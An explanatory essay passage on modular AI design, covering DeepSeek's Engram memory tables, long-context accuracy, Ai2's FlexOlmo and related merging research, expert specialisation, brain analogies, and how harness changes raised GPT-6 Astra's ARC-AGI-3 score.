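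The model with the 5.7-billion-parameter table beat the equal-sized model on all 27 tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading, programming and mathematics. Surprisingly, it gained more on reasoning than on trivia or obscure facts. The team suggests that looking up fixed phrases means the early layers don't have to reconstruct them, leaving more layers for harder work. They found that the numbers in the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the ordinary one, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the extra depth caused the gains.

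DeepSeek was testing its own design. It trained one model of each kind, so a one-point gap could be chance. The consistency across 27 tests is better evidence than any single score. The larger table improved 23 results further but made four worse, including programming. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the model needed more training to make full use of the larger table.

In a separate experiment, they attached tables of between 258,000 and 10 million slots to a model with 3 billion parameters. As the table grew, the loss fell along a power law, the same kind of curve that the Chinchilla formula uses for model size. Each doubling of the table therefore brought a smaller improvement than the last, but added hardly any arithmetic per token.

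### What happens when the table is missing

Engram is now part of a widely available model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) published in September 2026. The model has 552 billion ordinary parameters and 196 billion in its Engram tables. It looks up sequences of four tokens as well as two and three. For each token, it fetches 48 rows of 256 numbers, or about 12,000 of the 196 billion parameters in the tables.

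In *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues set all the tables in this model to zero. Its score on PopQA, which asks about little-known people and works, fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. The answers were still well formed but factually wrong. The team also compressed the tables to about one bit per number, which lowered the score by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of the subjects and by only 1.5 on the most popular. Asked who wrote the novel *The Pianoplayers*, the full model correctly named Anthony Burgess, while the compressed version named Ellen Gilchrist. The gate's value was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", so the network used the table mainly for the rare name.

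Cheng and colleagues had found the same pattern in their smaller model. With the table switched off, it kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA but 93% of its score on one reading comprehension test. An equal-sized model trained without a table scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, close to the 50.7 of the model with one, so the drop doesn't mean that the table supplied 71% of what the model knew. Training seems to have put facts in the table that it would otherwise have stored elsewhere in the network.

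The tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash take up 203 gigabytes (GB), or about 1.6 trillion bits. That is 1,600 times the figure Bostrom cites for a person's long-term memory, and a sixth of the one Hofman cites. Yet the complete model gets nearly half of the PopQA questions wrong, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much a system can reliably recall.

Adding a table doesn't always help. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on two small models called Metis-1.6, describes an Engram-style memory that both models stopped using during training, when their gates closed almost completely. The developer released them without the tables, and one was very slightly better without its table. The report attributes the gates' closing to hash collisions. Each table had only about 1.7 million rows, so common and rare phrases shared rows and the lookups returned too much noise. The developer plans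 to try again with a much larger table.

A table also gives engineers a convenient place to make corrections. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes a method that leaves the trained tables unchanged and stores a separate correction for each chosen sequence of tokens, which the model adds whenever that exact sequence appears. An engineer could presumably undo an edit by deleting its entry, which is much harder with a fact spread across ordinary weights. But the correction depends on the wording, so a question that describes a novel without naming it would not trigger an edit attached to the title.

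### Parameters, context window and outside store

A developer can put information in a model's parameters, in its context window, or in an outside store that the model searches.

| Place | Capacity | Cost of adding more | How reliably the model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 748 billion in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, including the tables | Training, fast memory and arithmetic for ordinary weights; mostly cheaper memory for a lookup table | Weak on rare facts: 52% on PopQA |
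| Context window | About a million tokens | The model must read and store every token | Falls as the text gets longer |
| Outside store | Trillions of tokens | Disk space, an index and a search for each question | Depends on the search and on how well the model uses the results |

A model keeps a cache of numbers for each token it has read in its context window. Long windows used to need a great deal of memory for this cache. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token, so a full window of about a million tokens takes just under a gigabyte. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much per token, which would have come to about 400 GB for the same window. The arithmetic for each new token now rises by only a quarter as the window fills from 4,000 tokens to a million. In the previous generation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro already needed only 27% of the arithmetic and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2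 needed at a million tokens, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*.

Some of these savings come from reading less. At each step, most layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash select 512 entries from the compressed cache and combine them with the latest 128 tokens. When the context window is full, these layers leave most of it unread, so the result depends on choosing the right entries. HelixML's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) notes that DeepSeek lists this kind of selection over extremely long texts among the areas that need more study.

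The model also has to process the text first. It uses 8 billion parameters for each input token, so a million tokens take at least 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 16 seconds on an H100 running at peak performance. A saved cache avoids repeating this work when the same text is used again, but new text must be processed in full.

Parameters and context compete for the same fast memory. Chen and colleagues found that storing the Engram tables on the chips of an eight-chip server took up 23.6 gibibytes (GiB) of each chip's memory and left a ninth as much room for the context cache as storing them in ordinary memory. They also found a way to cut the chip memory the tables use almost eightfold, which lowered the PopQA score by about one point.

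An outside store can be far larger than any context window. RETRO, a 2022 system and the best-known early example, searched trillions of tokens, more than a million times what a million-token window holds. People can add or delete documents without retraining the model, and many different models can use the same store, since they all take text as input. Bostrom expected digital minds to share memories by swapping data files, but warned that this would require a standard format. Plain text is such a format, whereas the rows of an Engram table are usable only by the network that trained with them.

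But the model has to find the right document and then use it correctly. If a search returns the relevant passage 90% of the time and the model uses it correctly 90% of the time, the answer will be right about 81% of the time. Both rates vary with the documents and the question, so no single figure describes how reliable outside stores are. The search results also have to go into the context window, where a long list of them brings back the problems of long inputs.

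### How accuracy falls as the input grows

In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on tasks such as finding scattered references, answering questions from documents and learning from examples, at input lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. On average, a model's score for lengths up to a million tokens was 24.3% lower than its score for lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 8.5% lower, while one version of GLM-4.7 scored 60.5% lower.

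The scores average over all the lengths up to the limit, so performance at a million tokens was probably lower. The researchers cut text from the middle for models whose windows were too short, so some of the loss reflects missing text rather than poor use of the text that remained. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, but its score for finding scattered references still fell from 85.0 to 49.7. It scored 98.3 at learning from long lists of labelled examples. That task is probably easier because many examples point to the same answer, while a question about one reference depends on finding that reference.

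Accuracy can fall at much shorter lengths. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Many models also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents never mentioned, with Llama 3.3 70B's rate rising from 42% to 54%. One model showed no loss, so the decline isn't inevitable over this range.

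How well a model uses information also depends on where it appears in the text. *General Decision Models* (2026) placed a relevant sentence at different points in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three models tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used the sentence least well when it was near the middle.

These results come mostly from models released before the summer of 2026, and newer models may do better. But the results show that the advertised size of a context window is a poor guide to how much of it a model can use.

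### Storing more and understanding more

Bostrom's idea is that a larger working memory would help a machine grasp complex relationships. Long inputs partly test this, and the results so far don't favour it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models solved problems less well in longer inputs, even when they could retrieve everything relevant and the researchers had removed all distractions. Better search within the input would not fix this. The study covered only five models and four tasks, but it suggests that finding information and reasoning with it are separate abilities.

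*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on easy tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens, but their performance collapsed on harder tasks of the same length.

Engram shows that storage can still help with reasoning indirectly, by taking over work the network would otherwise do. Cheng and colleagues tested the limits of this by dividing a fixed number of spare parameters between experts and tables in different proportions. The models did best with 20 to 25% of these parameters in the table. At about 60%, they did no better than a model with no table, because too little of the network was left to process what the table supplied.

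## FlexOlmo: joining parts that were trained separately

An Engram table works only with the network it was trained with. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has built a language model from parts that work together even though they were trained separately. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, which is intended for organisations such as hospitals and banks. These hold text that could improve a model but often can't share it.

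Sharing text with the developer of an ordinary model is also hard to reverse. Training on a newspaper's articles changes weights throughout the network, and nobody can later pick out those changes. A newsletter from Ai2 (2025) quotes the journalist Will Knight comparing this to trying to recover the eggs from a finished cake.

### How the blocks stay compatible

In each layer of a language model, a feed-forward network follows the attention step and processes each token separately. In FlexOlmo, all the data owners use the same attention layers, but each owner has its own feed-forward network in each of the model's 32 layers. Together, these 32 networks make up the owner's block.

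Ai2 first trained an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner takes a copy of this public model and adds a second copy of the feed-forward network beside the original in every layer. The owner freezes all the original weights and trains only the second copy on 50 billion tokens of private text.

Each owner trains a new block alongside the frozen copy, with input from attention layers that never change, so the block improves only by producing outputs that the rest of the public model can use. Because every owner trains with the same frozen copy, the blocks should also be compatible with one another.

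A small component called the router selects the blocks that process each token. If *x* is the list of numbers that the network has computed so far for the token, block *i* gets the score

*s*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is a list as long as *x*, and the dot means the same as in the formula for Engram's gate. An owner first sets *r*ᵢ to a numerical summary of its own documents, then adjusts it while training the block. The router selects the blocks with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighting each in proportion to *e* raised to its score. If it selects two blocks with scores of 2 and 1, the first gets 73% of the weight.

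During training, an owner can compare its block only with the public one, because the other owners' blocks are not available. The router might therefore score a newspaper's block above a hospital's on medical text. To reduce this risk, a negative constant *b*ᵢ lowers each private block's score, so the router selects that block only when it fits clearly better than the public one.

To combine the blocks, Ai2 places them side by side in each layer and stacks their *r* lists into one table. This requires no further training, although tuning the router on public text that resembles each owner's data helps a little. The full model has eight blocks and 37 billion parameters. For each token, it uses four blocks and the shared layers, which together have 20 billion parameters.

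An owner can withdraw by deleting its block and its row in the router. This removes everything the model learned from the private text, because that text changed no other weights. The optional tuning of the router may be a small exception, since it adjusts every row using public text chosen for its similarity to the private text.

### FlexOlmo against joint training

Ai2 took the role of every owner itself, dividing its text into a public set and seven others, including news, mathematics, code and Reddit posts. It first compared several methods using the public set and three of the others: mathematics, code and educational text.

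| Model | Average of all tests | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics specialist | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Code specialist | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| Average of the models' weights | 39.6 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Average of the models' predictions | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same compute | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
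| Joint training, same data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

The last two rows show how keeping the data apart affects performance. Training one mixture-of-experts model on all the text takes about twice as much compute as training the blocks separately. A jointly trained model with the same compute as FlexOlmo saw only half the text and did slightly worse. With twice the compute and all the text, it did 3.7 points better than FlexOlmo.

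FlexOlmo's lead over the public model is less impressive than it looks. Shi and colleagues claim an average improvement of 41%, but the averages they report work out to about 30% in this test and 24% in a larger one with all eight sets. Mathematics and programming account for two-thirds of the gain in the smaller test, and the public model was trained on little of either. FlexOlmo is also larger and had more training.

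In a fairer comparison, Ai2 started from a stronger public model, added blocks for mathematics and code, and compared the result with OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. FlexOlmo averaged 52.8 to OLMo 2's 49.8, but FlexOlmo took 2.5 times as much arithmetic to run.

The anchor seems to matter most. A version with blocks trained without it averaged 38.8, barely above the public model, and scored 19.3 on mathematics.

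Joining the blocks still weakens some of them. In the test with all eight sets, the full model scored 48.5 on mathematics, compared with 53.1 for the mathematics specialist, and 17.2 on programming, compared with 21.0 for the programming specialist. It beat the news specialist at writing news, 80.7 to 77.7.

Ai2 tested withdrawal by deleting the news block. The model got worse at writing news, while its other scores hardly changed. This was an easy test because the public model already scored 76.0 on news without training on the news set. Deleting the mathematics block would have been more revealing, since the public model can do so little mathematics on its own.

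Separate training protects the private text fairly well, but some of it can leak through a shared block. The team gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set and counted how many documents each could continue almost word for word in ten attempts. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen them.

### What happens when weights mix

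The simplest way to combine models is to average their weights, a method known as a model soup. It works only while the models remain similar. Suppose training on mathematics raises a weight from 1 to 3, while training on code lowers the same weight to −1. The average is 1, the starting value, so the combined model loses both changes. In Ai2's test, the averaged model scored 17.5 in mathematics, compared with 50.4 for the mathematics specialist.

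Longer training makes the problem worse. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started with a model whose average score across seven areas was 31.3 and trained copies of it on different subjects. Averaging the copies after a short course of training produced a model that scored 36.9. When some copies had also gone through a longer stage of training on text about their subjects, the averaged model scored 6.5.

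A developer can avoid this by running all the models and averaging their predictions instead. This method did better in Ai2's test, but every model has to process the text, and averaging still dilutes the predictions of a model that is good at math with those of several that are bad at it.

One way to specialise a model with less computing power is to leave its weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. For a table of weights *W*, the adapter consists of two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The layer then computes (*W* + *BA*)*x* instead of *Wx*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank (the width of the thin tables) of 64, *B* and *A* contain about 524,000 between them, or 3% as many.

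Adapters can replace most of FlexOlmo's full-size blocks. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) subtracted the public block from each of six private blocks and kept only the strongest patterns in the difference as an adapter. The resulting model averaged 47.18 with 10.75 billion parameters, compared with 45.46 and 33.27 billion for the model with full-size blocks. But the team chose the adapters' ranks by their scores on the same tests, which favours the adapters. The mathematics block also got worse when compressed, and reasoning tasks generally needed higher ranks than factual ones.

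A router limits interference by selecting adapters separately for each token. If an engineer adds two adapters to the same weights without a router, the layer computes (*W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂)*x* for every token. A legal question then also passes through the mathematics adapter, which was not trained on legal text. Nothing in that adapter's training ensures that *A*₂*x* is zero for legal tokens, so it can introduce errors. Any error also affects the input to the next layer, where both adapters add their outputs again.

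### Replacing one block with a better one

FlexOlmo shows that owners can add and remove blocks. Morrison and colleagues tested whether owners can also upgrade a block. Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), applies a similar design to post-training. They combined a 7-billion-parameter anchor with blocks for mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

Replacing the code block with one trained on newer data and given an added stage of reinforcement learning raised the programming score from 33.4 to 49.9. Chat improved by 1.9 points, and the other five areas changed by half a point or less. The router was the only other part that needed retraining.

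The savings grow with the number of blocks. A developer who adds ten subjects one at a time, retraining on every subject so far each time, needs 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 rounds of single-subject training. Training only the new block each time takes ten rounds. The combined BAR model averaged 49.1, nearly as good as the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything, though the retrained model was much better at programming (59.6 to 49.9).

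BAR's parts are less independent than FlexOlmo's because freezing all the shared layers didn't work for post-training. Learning to use tools, for example, involves new special tokens that frozen layers can't learn to represent. With those layers frozen, the tool-use block scored 20.3, hardly better than the 19.6 of a model with no such training. Unfreezing them raised the score to 46.4. BAR therefore lets the training of some blocks change shared layers, then averages the resulting versions of those layers. Deleting one of those blocks later would presumably leave traces of its training in the shared layers.

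The blocks also affected abilities that none of them was supposed to change. The anchor should have preserved the original model's chat score of 48.9, but the combined model scored 38.7.

Another weakness appeared when the team limited how many of the five blocks could process each token. With a limit of two, the mathematics score dropped from 56.2 to 23.4, although the mathematics block and the anchor together had scored 55.8. With a limit of four, the score recovered to 55.1. The router seems to have often left out the relevant block.

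The most serious limit is that upgrading the anchor, the part that makes the blocks compatible, requires retraining every block. An owner needs little compute to improve only the parts that depend on the anchor.

### Why an ordinary mixture of experts isn't modular

FlexOlmo has parallel blocks and a router, like an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. But developers train an ordinary model's experts together, and its router chooses experts separately for each token. Nothing in this process favors storing knowledge of a subject in one place.

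*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) tested the difference by removing experts. The team trained an ordinary model with 128 experts per layer on a trillion tokens, then kept only the experts most relevant to each subject. The model's scores on academic questions fell by about 10 percentage points with 32 experts left and by about 15 with 16 left. When the team grouped tokens by the experts they activated, the groups included prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

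Other research also finds little match between experts and subjects. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with published weights. For each expert in one layer, they found the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted these features into about 50 groups by meaning. If every expert had one subject, its features would all belong to one group. On average they fell into 11.3 groups, compared with 16.6 for random features, so the experts have some coherence but are far from having one subject each.

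Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. Developers usually penalise a model during training if it sends too many tokens to a few experts, so a batch of text about one subject has to spread across many of them. The model may also benefit from putting unrelated subjects in the same expert, because they seldom occur together and so rarely interfere. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) found that deeper layers sent even texts with unrelated meanings to almost the same experts.

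Removing a few experts often does little harm, which shows redundancy rather than modularity. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports an experiment on OLMoE, a model that uses eight experts per token in each layer. In the early and middle layers tested, removing seven of the eight in a single layer raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, making the correct token at most about 8% less probable. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, making the correct token about 35% less probable. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) looked for more specific damage, such as losing words about religion but not others, and found no reliable effect from removing one expert in one layer.

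Developers can make a jointly trained model more modular by changing how they train it. EMO restricts all the tokens in a document to the same limited pool of experts. Since a document is usually about one subject, groups of experts come to specialise in subjects such as health or politics without anybody assigning them. Keeping only a quarter of the experts then lowered scores by about 1 point instead of 10. The complete model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the ordinary one on four of five groups of tests, so greater modularity may slightly reduce performance.

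In a preliminary test, Wang, Bhagia and Min also retrained 32 of EMO's experts separately and put them back. The full model improved, but less than the 32 experts had by themselves.

No leading AI company appears to have said that it builds its main models from separately trained blocks. DeepSeek trains the experts together in its published designs, and OpenAI has disclosed too little about GPT-6 Astra to tell. Outside Ai2, Danish Foundation Models has shown the clearest interest. The project wants hospitals, universities and companies to contribute to Danish-language models without pooling their data. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) explains that full-size blocks made the combined model too large for many of the project's partners to run, so researchers in the project developed FlexMoRE.

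### Whether the brain has replaceable parts

The brain tolerates the removal of a part better than an ordinary mixture of experts does. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined a man who seemed to understand what people told him but could say little except "tan". After the man died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing tissue from both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, but he kept his intelligence and most of his older memories. He could also still learn new skills. With practice he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember having done it before.

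One such case doesn't prove that two abilities depend on separate parts, because the lost ability might be the harder one. Neuropsychologists therefore look for pairs of patients with opposite problems. Some people with brain damage can't recognise faces but can still recognise objects, and a few have the reverse problem. Both patterns are hard to explain if one general system handles all these tasks and some are just harder than others.

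These cases show specialisation without clean boundaries, so the brain is at best nearly decomposable, in Simon's terms. Stroke damage follows blood vessels rather than the borders of a function, and modern scans of the brain that Broca examined found damage well beyond the area he described. Brain imaging also shows that most regions are active during many different tasks. Children who lose the left half of the brain early in life often develop usable language with the right half, which shows that the same function can settle in different places.

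Surgeons can remove a damaged region of the brain, but nobody has replaced one with a better version or transferred a skill from one person to another by transplanting tissue. In experimental treatments for Parkinson's disease, doctors have implanted cells to supply dopamine, a chemical that patients' brains lack, but these cells don't transfer the donor's abilities.

FlexOlmo's blocks fit together because they all started as copies of the same network and were trained beside the same frozen anchor. Two people's brains have a similar layout, but their detailed connections developed separately and reflect different experience. Even if a surgeon could join every fibre between a transplanted region and the rest of the brain, neither would have learned to interpret the other's signals.

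## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: improving the software around a model

A language model and its harness are much easier to join than two brains, because they mostly exchange text. A programmer can often put a new model into an old harness, and can rewrite the harness without touching the model's weights. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of AI, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

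### What the benchmark asks

The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and either presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so it helps to remember what worked.

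ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game, and considered only games that at least two of them finished. It scores an AI by how few moves it needs. If people typically complete a level in *h* moves and the AI takes *a*, the level earns

score = (*h*/*a*)²

up to a cap slightly above full marks. An AI that takes 100 moves where people take 10 earns 1%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human median, when the level would be worth only 4% anyway. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the last carries a third of the marks and the first a fifteenth.

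A model that finished every level with 26% more moves than people would score about 62.7%, so Astra's score of 62.7% doesn't mean that it won 62.7% of the games. The human standard is also fairly demanding because it comes only from people who completed the level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### How each harness handles earlier moves

A model has no memory between requests, so for every move the harness sends it the current grid and a record of what has happened so far. The programmer decides what goes into that record.

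ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes each model chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

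The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 grids, while people need about 50 moves for a single level of one of the games.

The Provider Adapter harness changes both functions. It carries the model's private reasoning over from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation grows too long, it replaces the earlier part with a summary instead of deleting it, a method called compaction.

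Astra could make up for some of the loss by taking good notes. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, load and direction. A model that takes better notes therefore needs less help from the harness.

### What the gap between the scores measures

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on 55 semi-private games. It doesn't publish these games, but it has to send them to the companies whose models it tests.

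| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
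| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between their scores is smallest at maximum effort and largest at low effort. Reasoning effort mattered much more with the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter, where it made hardly any difference. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance.

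Oddly, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort when it used the Standard harness. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off writes more of its thinking into the visible reply, which this harness keeps.

Most of the lost marks probably came from unfinished games rather than wasted moves. Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort setting with both harnesses, out of 480 if ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six settings. The Provider Adapter's scores are too high for Astra to have failed many of the semi-private games with it, so most of the other 313 combinations must be ones Astra didn't solve with the Standard harness.

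The better harness also used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations and took less than a third as long. At maximum effort it still cost about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

This is a large gain from changing one part without retraining the model. But ARC Prize changed two functions together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. The harness also wasn't independent of the model, because OpenAI trains its models to reason privately, keep that reasoning in the conversation and continue from summaries. The Provider Adapter restored conditions that Astra had learned to rely on, so the same settings might do less for a model trained differently.

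### Why 62.7% is the like-for-like figure

OpenAI says in its launch post that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, citing the 99.9% score. In a footnote, it explains that it changed two settings to match real-world use and that neither change targets ARC-AGI-3. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex both use these settings, so OpenAI can argue that the higher score better reflects what its customers get.

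ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it. It thinks that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person, should need only the Standard harness. It doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI with either harness.

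The lower figure is the one to compare with earlier models because they ran under the same conditions. OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. News outlets repeated this comparison. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage did too, and gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%.

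Even identical treatment can favor some models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already in Anthropic's interface. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, responded that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He accepted that using different settings for different companies makes results harder to compare, but thought this was acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now labels each result with its harness.

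### Putting a newer model into the same harness

The opposite change is to keep the harness and replace the model. With the official harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so almost all of the improvement came from the last two replacements.

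A newer model doesn't always help. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18%, though both scores are so close to zero that the drop means little. The benefit also depends on the task. OpenAI's launch table shows Astra well ahead of Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work (57.9% to 37.3%), but barely ahead on the programming test DeepSWE (74.1% to 72.7%).

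Separating the effects of the model and the harness requires scores for both models with both harnesses. OpenAI's July experiment and ARC Prize's September results come close to providing them. The Astra figures here are for maximum effort.

| Model | Official harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

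Changing both the model and the harness raises the score by 85.3 points. Changing the model first adds 49.4 points, and changing the harness then adds 35.9. In the reverse order, the harness adds 25 points and the model adds 60.3. Averaged over the two orders, the model accounts for about 64% of the gain and the harness for about 36%.

This is only a rough division, because the two rows use different games and OpenAI ran the Sol test itself. ARC Prize's technical paper describes the semi-private games as harder, but its current testing policy describes the public ones as harder. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, a harness could add at most 37.3 points to Astra's 62.7%, so this division may understate the harness's share.

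The 100% ceiling on scores has since become a bigger problem. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Scores this high leave almost no room to measure further improvement in the model or the software around it.

Other harnesses have produced larger gains or none. TNW reports that with a harness from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model search the record of its moves by running Python code. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The technical paper cites these results as evidence that harnesses designed around familiar games don't carry over reliably to new ones.

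### When the parts come to depend on each other

Engineers noticed long before language models that a machine-learning system is hard to improve one part at a time. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google wrote that "changing anything changes everything". A model learns to weigh all its inputs together, so changing one can change how much weight the others should get. They also warned about adding corrections on top of an existing model, because improving that model later can make the whole system worse.

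Suppose a model underestimates delivery times by two days, and a programmer adds two days to each of its answers so that customers get accurate dates. Replacing the model with a better one that lacks this bias then makes the system less accurate, because every date is two days too late until somebody finds and removes the correction.

A harness can contain many corrections of this kind. An instruction to check everything three times may help a model that makes many mistakes but only slow down a more reliable one. Rules about reply format can also cause trouble. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* explains that a model's structured reply must contain exactly one action, and that the harness otherwise asks again. A new model that tends to list alternatives could waste many attempts, however well it understood the game. The guide recommends using the harness to detect when a change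 to code or prompts has made performance worse, which is a precaution against this sort of failure.

OpenAI says that commercial developers optimise their harnesses for each model's features and quirks. This improves the current model's performance but leaves developers with more to redo for the next one. OpenAI changed Codex's harness alongside the release of Astra. Codex had relied on compaction, the method of summarising earlier messages that helped so much on ARC-AGI-3, but each summary can leave out details such as why an earlier repair failed. With Astra, Codex can instead keep notes and search the earlier conversation. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental option and planned to make it Astra's default within weeks. If the option works as described, compaction had become a limitation for a model able to manage its own records, although it had been a great improvement on deleting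 old messages.

ARC Prize found that one prize-winning entry in a competition to build open-source players for ARC-AGI-3 got its best score with all its extra components switched off. One entry is weak evidence, but it shows why developers need to test whether each addition still helps.

Some replacements do go smoothly. OpenAI's launch post quotes Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, as saying that Astra improved Devin's software testing "right out of the box". He was speaking as a business partner in an advertisement, so this is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's scores. His claim is still plausible, because a harness that uses ordinary text and code doesn't depend much on which model supplies them. But another company's model presumably couldn't use private reasoning stored in a form that only the original model's developer can read.

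Useful parts of a harness can also move into the model. The technical paper gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique for getting better answers from GPT-3. OpenAI later trained its o1 model to reason this way without being told to, so developers had less use for software they had built to draw out such reasoning. In this respect, the boundary between model and harness is less stable than the one between FlexOlmo's blocks, which stays fixed.

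### Whether the gain counts as intelligence

A sceptic could object that a better harness shows the skill of engineers and adds nothing to the model's intelligence. ARC Prize took this view at first and kept specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard. It released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves, to show how misleading such scores could be.

The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no solutions or advice about the games. Astra still had to discover the rules, and the harness let it keep what it had discovered. Similarly, Henry Molaison kept his intelligence despite his memory loss, but he would have struggled with a game whose rules he had to work out afresh every few minutes. Restoring his memory would have let him do much more with the same intelligence.

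The argument from modularity concerns what a whole system can do, so it doesn't depend on whether a gain comes from the model or the harness. That distinction does matter when comparing AI with people. ARC Prize's human testers naturally remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that retains reasoning brings the AI's conditions closer to theirs.

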